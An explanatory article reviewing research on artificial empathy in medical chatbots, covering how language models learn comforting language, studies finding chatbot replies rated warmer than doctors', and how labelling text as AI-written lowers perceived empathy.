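# Artificial empathy in medical chatbots: when comfort reads as inauthentic

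## What empathy means in medicine and how a chatbot comes to express it

Artificial empathy is the outward expression of empathy by a computer system, such as a chatbot that answers a worried patient with "I am sorry to hear that" or a care robot that nods while someone talks. In *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026) apply the term to what a system does in front of its user, not to the computation behind it. They counted the papers on a large preprint archive with empathy in the title or abstract: 2 in 2015, 42 in 2020 and 328 in 2025. Health care is a common setting for this work. The review *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reports that raters who do not know who wrote a reply tend to find a chatbot's text more empathic than a health professional's. However, people who know they are dealing with a machine can find its comfort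 false.

### Four replies to a chest pain

A person writes to a chatbot that their chest hurts, that the pain spreads to their arms, and that breathing and moving make it worse. *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024) uses this case in its experiments because the symptoms suggest heart trouble, although harmless muscle tension often causes them. The person has good reason to be afraid and cannot tell whether the cause is serious. The four replies below adapt the ones Seitz tested.

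| Reply | Wording | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | "I understand your worry. I feel your fear." | Cognitive and affective empathy |
| Sympathetic | "I am sorry to hear that." | Sympathy |
| Helping | "I will do my best to help you." | Behavioural empathy |
| Plain | "When did the pain start? Is it there when you rest?" | No stated feeling |

The sharing reply combines two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means understanding what another person feels and why, and "I understand your worry" or "that sounds frightening" expresses it. Affective empathy means feeling with another person, or saying that one does, as in "I feel your fear". In people, cognitive empathy takes some thought, since one has to picture another mind and keep it separate from one's own, while affective empathy is closer to a reflex, as when someone starts to cry at the sight of another person crying. The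 two are harder to separate in writing, because anyone who writes a fitting "I feel your fear" must first have read the message and worked out that its author is afraid. For that reason Seitz put both into a single "empathetic" condition. The distinction still matters for a chatbot, because "I feel your fear" makes a claim about the chatbot itself, whereas "that sounds frightening" comments on the patient's situation.

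Sympathy is feeling sorry for someone, without necessarily sharing their feelings. Patients do not always welcome it. In a study that Howcroft and colleagues summarise, patients described health workers' sympathy as shallow, dutiful pity, concerned more with the observer's comfort than with the patients' needs. Bereaved families, however, have valued personal sympathy cards, so the occasion seems to matter a good deal.

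Behavioural empathy means showing concern by helping or offering to help. Psychologists disagree about whether people help someone in distress out of altruism or because they want something in return or relief from their own discomfort. The help looks much the same either way, so this kind of empathy is the easiest to reproduce in software.

The plain reply contains no empathic language, meaning wording that acknowledges, shares or responds to another person's feelings, whatever the writer feels. The reply is still useful, because questions like these help to tell a strained muscle from a heart attack. Some researchers would even count it as empathic, because they consider follow-up questions one way a listener shows empathy.

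### Clinical empathy

Empathy means more in everyday English than it does in medicine. Howcroft and colleagues quote the common dictionary definition, "the ability to understand and share the feelings of another", and trace how the word came to mean this. The German philosopher Robert Vischer coined *Einfühlung*, "feeling-into", in 1873 for the way a viewer projects feeling into a work of art. The word "empathy" had entered English by 1909, still mostly in that artistic sense, and social psychologists gave it its interpersonal meaning only in the late 1940s. The psychoanalyst Theodor Reik had already complained in 1935 that the concept "has come to mean so much that it is beginning to mean nothing".

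In the 1950s and 1960s, health care dropped the sharing of feelings from its idea of empathy. Clinical empathy, also called therapeutic empathy, usually means that the clinician understands the patient's perspective, communicates that understanding and acts on it. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), a University of Cambridge study, adopts this definition from Mercer and Reynolds (2002). With the chest-pain patient, a doctor would work out that the person is afraid of dying, say something like "you're worried that this is your heart", and order a heart tracing. In fuller versions, the doctor also checks with the patient that this understanding is right before acting on it.

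There are practical reasons for leaving out shared feeling. Mai and Li (2026) argue in *Correlational Linkages Between Doctor Empathy and Doctor-Rated Patient Adherence* that strong emotional synchrony with a patient can impair a doctor's judgement. *Empathy AI in healthcare* cites research linking emotion-sharing to more burnout among health workers, and cognitive empathy and compassion to less.

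If clinical empathy does not require the doctor to feel the patient's fear, a chatbot's lack of feeling cannot by itself rule it out. Anyone who thinks a chatbot lacks clinical empathy has to argue that it doesn't understand the patient, but in a text chat the patient sees only the other two steps, the words and the help. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, a study of messages in primary care, found that clinicians seldom expressed empathy outright in their own messages, although most acknowledged and directly addressed the difficulty the patient had raised.

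### Why medicine cares, and how strong the evidence is

The usual argument is that patients who feel understood trust their doctor, which leads them to disclose more and then to follow the recommended treatment more closely (adherence). The study *Bridging the trust gap* reports a direct positive link between physicians' empathy and patients' trust. The older review *Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians* describes patients who hint at private matters through posture and gesture before speaking of them, and who reveal more when the doctor also responds without words. A text chatbot can't exchange these nonverbal cues, so it has to draw out symptoms and private concerns through text alone.

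Mai and Li recently surveyed doctors in primary-level clinics in the Chinese province of Zhejiang about patients with high blood pressure and diabetes, and analysed 459 responses. Doctors with higher empathy scores rated their patients as more adherent, but the link was weak. A doctor one standard deviation above the average in empathy reported adherence about 0.17 standard deviations higher, where the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The same doctors supplied both scores at the same time, so the link may reflect how doctors see themselves as much as what patients do. Mai and Li also tested whether empathy might work through the doctor's emotional energy or treatment behaviour, and found support for neither.

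Researchers more often report experimental results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose one group reads the sympathetic reply and rates its warmth at 5.0 on average on a seven-point scale, while another group reads the plain reply and rates it at 4.5. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, then d = (5.0 − 4.5) / 1 = 0.5. If ratings vary much more, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the same difference gives d = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap heavily. If ratings are bell-shaped and d = 0.5, about 69% of the plain group would fall below the sympathetic group's average, compared with 50% if the replies made no difference.

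*Therapeutic modulation of empathy* reports an overall effect of d = 0.58 across thirteen studies of empathy training with 1,315 participants, so teaching empathy appears to work moderately well. The size of the effect depends on who does the scoring. For training with simulated situations, it was 0.46 when participants rated themselves and 1.27 when independent observers rated them.

It is much less certain whether better communication changes what patients do. *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners' communication and patient adherence to treatment* pooled five randomised trials that measured whether patients took their medication. The gain was 0.53 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 1.11, results varied widely between trials, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Most of the evidence that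 empathy improves adherence is still correlational.

### From written scripts to learned comfort

A person wrote every comforting sentence in Seitz's chatbots in advance. Seitz built four versions with a tool called SnatchBot. All of them followed the same fixed dialogue, asked for age, gender and symptoms, and let participants answer by button where possible. Three versions added three or four empathic sentences per conversation, each in its own style. One of these sentences, "I feel sorry for you", appeared at a set point in the script regardless of how the participant felt. At the end, every participant saw the same three possible causes: muscular tension (7 in 10 patients), a problem of the thoracic spine (2 in 10) and heart attack (fewer than 1 in 10).

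Current chatbots generate their sentences with a large language model, rather than having people write them in this way. Such a model is a program that continues a text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next. It learns to produce comforting language in roughly three stages.

In the first stage, developers train the model to predict text using a very large body of human writing, including letters, novels, advice columns and patient forums. In such writing, people who say they are frightened often get a kind answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit these patterns, so "I'm so sorry you're going through this" becomes a likely continuation of a message about chest pain and fear. Jokes and rude dismissals also become likely continuations, because people write those too.

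Next, the developers train the model on sample conversations in which an assistant answers the way they want. This narrows the range of replies, and the rude dismissal mostly disappears.

In the last stage of training, people compare several answers to the same message and mark the best one, and a second program learns to predict their choices. The model is then trained to give answers that this program scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that open with a kind sentence, the model will open with one more often, including in conversations that no rater saw. A mild preference repeated over many comparisons is enough, even if the raters were not thinking about empathy.

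Developers can also ask for warmth directly. *Empathy AI in healthcare* describes how Google researchers trained a medical chatbot on transcripts and health records, then prompted it to play patient, physician and critic in turn. The critic judged the conversations on honesty, politeness and expressions of care, and its comments were used to improve them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, works with hundreds of physicians who write detailed rubrics for judging health answers. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) lists communication among the qualities they assess, along with accuracy, safety and the decision to send someone to a doctor.

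The user's wording also matters. When the Cambridge researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude items from an empathy questionnaire in January 2024, the chatbots responded with disclaimers about empathy in AI. They produced usable comforting sentences after the researchers described an imaginary situation and asked for an example of what the chatbot would say.

Studies of scripted and generated comfort provide different kinds of evidence. With a script, an experimenter can change one sentence, keep everything else the same and measure the effect. A generated reply can respond to details the patient gives, such as pain that has spread to the arms, but it varies from one patient to the next and often surrounds its comfort with several paragraphs of advice. A finding about "I feel sorry for you" in a button-driven dialogue is therefore good evidence about that sentence, but weaker evidence about a fluent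 page of text that includes it.

### Where patients meet such language in 2026

General chatbots are the most common place for people to ask AI about their health. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Half a year earlier, its report *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) found that health care accounted for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. Two surveys in the United States found fairly similar rates of use. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June for the Pew Research Center, and 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes.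 In the same survey, 25% said they use chatbots to find out what is causing symptoms, 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and 18% to ask about health matters they are uncomfortable talking about.

Dedicated symptom checkers, which question the user and then list likely causes much as Seitz's chatbots did, now share this work with general chatbots, which now have health products of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting adult users in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. In August, the software company Epic announced that a US hospital group had adopted Emmie, an assistant in the patient portal MyChart that answers questions about a patient's own chart (*Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart*, 2026).

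Comfort comes closest to being the service itself in mental health, both in dedicated apps and in general chatbots. In KFF's poll, 16% of adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, as had 28% of those under 30. Nine per cent of all adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion. Of those who used AI for mental health, 42% later saw a professional about it, compared with 58% of those who used it for physical health.

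Patients also receive machine-written comfort under a doctor's name. Clinicians in the health system shared by Washington University in St. Louis and the hospital group BJC receive more than 5 million patient messages a year, and the system has adopted an Epic tool that suggests replies. At the Houston health system Memorial Hermann, a related Epic tool drafts comments on test results, which clinicians can edit before sending. Epic says the tool has helped write over 55,000 messages there. Memorial Hermann (2026) reports 32% fewer follow-up questions from patients when clinicians began with a draft, though clinicians may be more likely to use a draft when the result is simple. Research on such tools is less favorable. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Several reported that the drafts were empathetic, but few clinicians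 used them in practice, and those who did nearly always had to edit the text before sending it.

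## Perceived empathy: why chatbot replies are rated warmer than doctors' replies

Perceived empathy is how empathic a reader judges a message to be. Readers do not have to judge what the writer felt, so researchers can measure it the same way for a chatbot's reply as for a doctor's. Many studies have compared the two since 2023, and the chatbot's replies have usually been rated more empathic. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), the psychologist Desmond Ong calls this pattern the "AI advantage".

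### How researchers measure it

Most studies measure perceived empathy with a single question. A rater reads a patient's message and a reply, then scores the reply, typically from 1 ("not empathetic") to 5 ("very empathetic"). If three raters gave the sympathetic reply to the chest-pain patient a 4, a 4 and a 3, its perceived empathy would be 3.67. Raters usually have to decide for themselves what empathy means, and the question's wording varies between studies. Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, asked how "empathetic or friendly" each reply was, so a merely polite reply could score well.

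A more careful instrument, the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, has ten items on topics such as listening, understanding and shared decisions. Raters score each item from 1 to 5, for a total between 10 and 50. Some researchers also measure different kinds of empathy separately. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had people score relationship advice for cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy, where motivational empathy is roughly the wish to help.

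The choice of raters matters too. Studies have used doctors, medical students, paid online participants, and "patient proxies", who are patients judging replies to someone else's question. Raters usually aren't told who wrote which reply, but this blinding is hard to maintain because chatbot prose is so recognisable. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared doctors with ChatGPT on questions about medicines, and there the doctors did better. Evaluators at three levels of expertise identified the chatbot's replies in 69, 70 and 70 of 70 cases. Raters who can recognise the chatbot this easily may let their opinion of machines affect their scores.

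### The Reddit study of 2023

Much of this research goes back to *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 195 random questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer members' medical questions and moderators check the volunteers' credentials. Each question already had a doctor's answer, and in December 2022 the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals read each pair of replies in random order and scored both.

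Of the chatbot's replies, 45.1% had an average of 4 ("empathetic") or more across their three scores, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' replies. The mean score was 3.65 for the chatbot and 2.15 for the doctors. In 78.6% of the 585 evaluations, the professional preferred the chatbot's reply overall.

Some of the doctors' replies were very short. One doctor told someone who had splashed bleach in an eye and feared blindness that it "sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. That reply scored 2.33 for empathy. The chatbot's reply opened with "I'm sorry to hear that", gave several paragraphs on rinsing technique and warning signs, and scored 4.67.

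The ratings for another pair of replies are harder to explain by kind words. A runner had hit their head on a metal bar, and the doctor listed eight warning signs and told them to rush to the emergency room if any appeared. The chatbot's reply was much longer but contained no expression of sympathy. The three evaluators thought the doctor's information slightly better (4.67 against 4.33), yet all of them preferred the chatbot's reply, and they rated it 4.67 for empathy against the doctor's 2.33. Readers evidently respond to more than empathic language when they score empathy.

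The obvious explanation is length, since the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52. Ayers and colleagues found that the gap narrowed but did not close when doctors wrote more. Evaluators still preferred the chatbot 71.4% of the time when the doctor's reply was longer than the median, and 62.0% of the time when it was in the longest quarter. This is a limited test, because the longest quarter began at about 62 words, less than a third of the chatbot's average, and hardly any doctors' replies were long enough for a fair comparison.

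The five evaluators were also co-authors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the scores. No patient rated anything.

### Fifteen studies reviewed

By late 2024 there were enough similar studies for a review to combine them. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* covers 15 studies, and in 13 of them raters gave at least one chatbot significantly higher empathy scores than the human professionals. In the other two, both on skin disease, dermatologists did better. The review could pool 13 of the 15 studies, all of which tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in the chatbot's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This measure is interpreted like Cohen's d, so the effect counts as large.

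The reviewers convert the average gap of 0.87 standard deviations into the probability that a randomly drawn chatbot reply scores higher than a randomly drawn human reply. If both sets of scores are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the two drawn scores averages 0.87 and has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The chatbot reply scores higher whenever this gap is above zero. The probability of that is the share of a standard bell curve below 0.87 / 1.41 = 0.62, or about 73%.

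The studies behind this average varied widely, from 2.08 in the chatbot's favour, for replies to patients' complaints, to 0.99 in the doctors' favour, for skin problems. An estimated 97% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51, with a confidence interval that included zero, while the nine GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03.

The reviewers judged the risk of bias moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Fourteen of the 15 used home-made measures, mostly the single question described above. The one study that used the validated CARE measure, in which patient proxies compared ChatGPT with neurologists, found a difference of 1.38 points on the 10-to-50 scale, or 0.15 standard deviations. That study is weak evidence because it used only four patient questions, but it suggests that a single-question rating may exaggerate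 the gap.

Only two of the 15 studies in the review had clinicians answer their own patients with access to the records. One, on messages to an internal medicine practice, favoured the chatbot by 0.48, while the other, one of the dermatology studies, favoured the doctors by 0.99. Both results fall below the pooled average. These studies are the closest this literature comes to ordinary care, but two are too few to be conclusive, especially as the dermatology study tested the older GPT-3.5.

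A newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), found ten studies, none of them a randomised trial, and could pool only four for empathy. The pooled effect was 1.02, but the review adds limited new evidence because it draws on several of the same studies, including those of Ayers and Armbruster. Beyond medicine, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* accompanies a broader review by Ong and colleagues. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, from October 2026, compared replies from two later models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with doctors' replies on Reddit. Assessors rated the doctors' replies worse in nine of ten respects, including empathy. They were also more likely to disagree that replies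 were empathetic when these came from GPT-5 rather than Gemini, so warmth varies between models of the same generation.

### Separating the words from the name

Blind ratings don't show whether readers would still prefer the chatbot's replies if they knew the source. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested this with 65 of the questions that Ayers and colleagues had used. Each of their 1,454 online participants in the United States read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and scored the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers independently varied who had written the reply and whom they named as its author, so half the combinations named the wrong author. The table gives the mean empathy scores.

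| Actual author | Participants told "doctor" | Participants told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Averaged over the two labels, the chatbot's text scored 3.48 and the doctors' text 2.46, a difference of about 1.0. Averaged over the two kinds of text, replies with a doctor's name scored 3.12 and replies with a chatbot's name 2.82, a difference of 0.3. The text therefore affected scores about three times as much as the name. A doctor's name raised the score of either text by a similar amount. Even when replies were correctly labeled, the chatbot scored higher than the doctors, 3.30 to 2.58, and it also scored higher on trust, 3.58 to 3.12.

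Chatbot replies presented under a doctor's name received the highest ratings. Patients get something similar when a clinician sends a machine-written draft, although the clinician has had the chance to edit it. Ruben and colleagues argue that clinicians should tell patients about the chatbot's role, but accept that doing so may make the replies seem less warm.

The experiment's results call for caution because the researchers recruited 2,484 people and dropped 1,030 who failed checks, such as correctly recalling the stated author. In the final sample, the groups told that a chatbot wrote the text were about half the size of the groups told that a doctor did. If the checks removed more people from one side than the other, the remaining groups may differ in ways other than the label. This problem matters less for the large gap between the two kinds of text, because that gap appears within each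 label.

### What the chatbot's replies contain

Ruben and colleagues also asked what readers were responding to. Eleven research assistants, who did not know that chatbots were involved, coded the same replies for 13 elements on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). These were some of the results:

| Element | Chatbot | Doctor | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
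| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Validates feelings or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

The chatbot did offer more comfort than the doctors, but the widest gaps were in signs that the writer had time, had read the message closely and expected to go on helping. This fits the case of the runner with the head injury, whose chatbot reply scored so well although it expressed no sympathy. It also suggests that, for the chest-pain patient, "I am sorry to hear that" may add less to perceived empathy than mentioning the pain in the arms and explaining what to do next.

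The coded elements explained 62% of the variation in empathy scores among the doctors' replies but only 22% among the chatbot's. So doctors who wrote this way tended to score higher, but the coding did not capture most of what made one chatbot reply seem warmer than another.

*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' replies to 100 questions on iCliniq, a paid service for asking doctors questions, with the replies ChatGPT and Gemini gave to the same questions in May 2025. Two coders labelled every sentence as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions, such as compassion, fear or hope. Neutral sentences dominated all 100 of the doctors' replies and 99 of each chatbot's.

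The share of compassionate sentences did not differ significantly between doctors and chatbots, but the range of emotions did. Coders could not name a third emotion, counting neutral as the first, in 58 of the doctors' replies, 34 of ChatGPT's and 17 of Gemini's. The wording also differed. Doctors wrote "I understand your concern" or "I hope this helps", whereas a chatbot might write "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated". Burns and colleagues conclude that wording, more than the amount of compassion, accounts for chatbots' higher ratings in other studies. This is an inference, because nobody rated the warmth of these replies. The researchers had also deleted greetings such as "Hi, Welcome" from the doctors' answers, which made them slightly less friendly.

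Gemini's replies averaged 889 words, ChatGPT's 477 and the doctors' 194. Gemini's were also harder to read, requiring more than eleven years of schooling compared with about nine for the doctors', according to a formula based on word and sentence length. A frightened patient may well find a long answer attentive and still fail to follow it.

### Are the doctors a fair comparison?

The doctors on Reddit were answering strangers, anonymously and without pay. Quartz, a business news site, objected in July 2026 that they were answering posts between seeing other patients and could never write as much as a model built to elaborate. Ruben and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own data. A doctor who is accountable to a patient would probably write differently, so neither study shows that doctors lack empathy in their practices.

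Comparisons with other human writers only partly answer this objection. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants, using ten short accounts of good and bad personal experiences, none from a medical consultation. The human replies came from people the researchers had chosen for their compassionate writing in the first two experiments, and from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line in the last two.

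The participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate every time. In the third experiment, its replies averaged 4.08 on a five-point scale, while those of the crisis volunteers averaged 3.47. The volunteers scored no higher than the lay writers. GPT-4's advantage shrank but remained when the replies were labelled with who wrote them. The gap was also wider for painful experiences than for happy ones, which is relevant to medicine. Hurry is a less plausible explanation here than on Reddit, but the volunteers had trained for telephone calls, where tone of voice and pauses convey much of the compassion. They may be at their worst when writing to an imaginary person.

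Two other results suggest that the chatbot's lead depends on the setting. In one study from the 2025 review, ChatGPT's full replies to questions about breast reconstruction were rated more empathetic than those of surgeons and other clinicians, but its brief replies were not rated significantly differently from theirs. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026) used end-of-life scenarios from intensive care and found no clear difference between doctors and AI working alone. Health professionals gave an empathy score of 4 or more to about 43% of the doctors' explanations and 42% of the AI's, compared with 85% of AI drafts that a doctor had revised.

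### The wisdom-of-the-crowd argument

If hurry doesn't fully explain the gap, the way models learn may explain some of the rest. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton compares the AI advantage to the "wisdom of the crowd". In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses of an animal's weight at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the actual weight.

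If each guess misses by around 50 kilograms in a random direction, the average of n independent guesses misses by around 50/√n, because the errors tend to cancel. With 100 guesses, the average misses by around 5 kilograms, which is closer than almost every individual guess.

Thornton argues that something similar happens to comforting language. A person answering a frightened patient may be tired or tactless, or may start talking about their own chest pain. A model trained on millions of such messages predicts what support typically looks like, which leaves out these individual lapses. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy", he told the Association for Psychological Science. By this account, a chatbot can outscore most individual writers without being unusually empathetic.

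The argument explains well why model replies so rarely go wrong in tone and why even hand-picked human writers lost to GPT-4. It explains the length of model replies less well. Averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions, and doctors on a busy forum all err toward brevity, so their fifty-word answers would average out at about fifty words. The extra length probably comes from the later stages of training, when developers reward the replies that people prefer, whether or not those replies are typical. Nobody has yet tested Thornton's analogy, for example by comparing a chatbot's reply with a blend of many doctors' replies to the same patient.

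### Whose question is it?

All the raters in the 15 reviewed studies, and all the participants in the experiments of Ruben and Ovsyannikova, were observers rather than the patients receiving the replies. Observers judge whether a reply sounds caring, but a patient with chest pain also wants to know whether to call an ambulance, and bears the consequences of the answer. The 2025 review cites evidence that health professionals and their patients score empathy differently, so the observers' scores may not match the scores patients would give.

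Unlike most studies, Armbruster and colleagues used real patients as raters, 64 of them in Germany. The patients gave ChatGPT's replies 4.18 for empathy and those from the doctors of an online advice service 2.70, though they were judging answers to other people's questions. For 16 of ChatGPT's 100 replies, at least one specialist thought that the advice could do harm. The specialists marked these replies down on usefulness and correctness, but the patients found them just as empathic and useful as the rest, so a high empathy score is not evidence that a reply is safe. The online doctors, however, gave potentially harmful advice more often than ChatGPT did.

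Some experiments do put people's own feelings at stake. In one by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), described by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the people who received the replies rated them. They felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones when they did not know the source, but equally heard by both when the replies were accurately labeled. In another experiment, people who disclosed their emotions for 25 minutes benefited whether they believed their partner was a person or a machine. These results make it unlikely that the whole advantage arises because the raters are detached observers, but neither experiment involved a doctor or a medical question.

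In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic typed messages about their own medical complaints to AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, up to five days before an urgent appointment. They reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes towards AI improved. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how patients would have rated a doctor's messages. A doctor also watched every chat and discussed it with the patient before the patient filled in the questionnaire, which may have raised the scores. None of the studies described here has had patients rate both a chatbot's and a doctor's reply to a question of their own.

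## The AI label: the same words count for less when a machine is named as author

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the mental health service Koko, announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people with the help of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Koko's users ask one another for support, and for a short time those giving it could have a program called Koko Bot draft a reply, which they then edited, sent or rejected, according to Gizmodo. In the thread, quoted in Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Morris wrote that people rated messages written with the bot significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and that replies went out in about half the time. But he added that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped to write them, and Koko withdrew the bot. According to Canadian Healthcare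 Technology, Morris thought this was because machines have no lived experience, so "I understand" sounds false coming from one.

The widely shared Koko story is poor evidence. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports that users apparently got no warning in advance. Morris disputed this, saying that Koko explained the bot when people signed up and that each message it had helped with carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" (Gizmodo Australia). If he is right, the people who gave the high ratings had already seen the label. Lethbridge (2023), a short radio station item in *Stephen*, adds that the "people" who learned the truth were Morris and his own team. Koko published no ratings from before and after the discovery, so nobody can tell how much effect it had.

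### Separating the label from the text

The label effect is the change in ratings of identical text when readers are told that an AI rather than a human wrote it. Suppose half the readers of "I am sorry to hear that" are told a doctor wrote it and rate its empathy 4.0 on average, while the other half are told a chatbot wrote it and rate it 3.6. The label effect is then 3.6 − 4.0 = −0.4.

How good the text is can only be judged by comparing different texts under the same name. Outside the laboratory the two are mixed together, because a chatbot's message comes with both the chatbot's wording and the chatbot's name. Roughly speaking, the gap a patient perceives between the two messages is

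gap = advantage of the chatbot's text − cost of the chatbot's name

In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, readers rated the chatbot's text about 1.0 point higher than the human-written text, and labeling it as AI lowered its rating by about 0.3 points. The chatbot therefore stayed ahead even when readers knew it was the author. If the human writers were better or the label lowered ratings more, that lead could disappear or reverse.

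*AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, found that people felt equally heard by correctly labelled human and AI replies. Participants described a complicated situation they were dealing with, then read a reply written by either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers varied the name on the reply independently of its real author. Bing Chat's wording and a human name each made people feel more heard, so the two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were correct. The human writers had only one person's troubles to respond to and no queue of patients, which may be why the chatbot's wording had a smaller advantage here than it had over the hurried doctors on Reddit.

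### Nine studies with identical text

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote every reply and only the stated author changed. In study 1a, the researchers told some of the 725 participants that they were paired with an AI and the rest that they were paired with another participant. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while their partner supposedly wrote a reply. Both groups waited the same time because an instant reply would have revealed that an AI wrote it.

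Replies labeled as human scored higher for empathy than those labeled as AI (d = 0.34), which means a random rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time. People who believed a human had answered also reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held across different reply lengths, response delays and language models.

Dora Zhao, a PhD student at Stanford, repeated study 1a as a class project in December 2025, using Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the replies. Zhao (2025), *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, recruited 348 people and excluded 76, mostly for failing an attention check (66 people). The label effect was d = 0.47. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7 and includes the original 0.34, so the higher figure is not evidence that people have become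 harsher on machines. The result does suggest that a better model doesn't remove the penalty.

The label's effect also depends on the kind of empathy. In a later set of studies, Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to write replies that each stressed one kind: understanding, sharing the feeling, or caring and wanting to help. According to a summary in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated the understanding replies almost the same under either label, but rated the sharing and caring replies as more empathic when they seemed to come from a human. Study 1a had not shown this pattern, but Zhao's data did, with no significant gap for understanding and larger, significant gaps for sharing and caring. For the patient with chest pain, naming the chatbot as the source should therefore weaken "that sounds frightening" only a little and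 "I feel your fear" more.

Some participants in the "human" group suspected that their partner had used AI, though nobody had suggested it. The stronger their suspicion, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. This fits the idea that machine involvement makes even a human's message seem less empathic, but a bland reply could also have led people to suspect a machine. Zhao found a similar tendency in a much smaller sample, but it was not statistically significant.

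Rubin and colleagues also let participants choose between an immediate answer from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, saying they expected a human to understand them better, care more and leave them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted speed or were curious. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (Steigman, 2025) reports that people were willing to wait days or even weeks. Some chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written, even without a reply.

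### Medical advice with a machine's name on it

None of those experiments concerned illness. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested the label on medical questions in two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read four exchanges between a layperson and a digital health platform, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to escape) and acid reflux. One group read that a doctor had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third that an AI and a doctor had worked together. ChatGPT had drafted all of the answers and a doctor had edited them, so only the third description was true.

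In the first experiment, with 1,050 people from about 60 countries, answers labelled as a doctor's were rated more empathetic than those labelled as AI's (d = 0.27) and those with a joint doctor and AI label (d = 0.26). Reliability ratings differed by almost the same amounts (d = 0.28 and 0.29). Readers found the answers equally easy to understand whatever the label, so the AI labels did not lower every rating. The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the United Kingdom by age, gender and ethnicity, found the same pattern. Its participants were also less willing to follow the advice when the label mentioned AI (d of at least 0.31).

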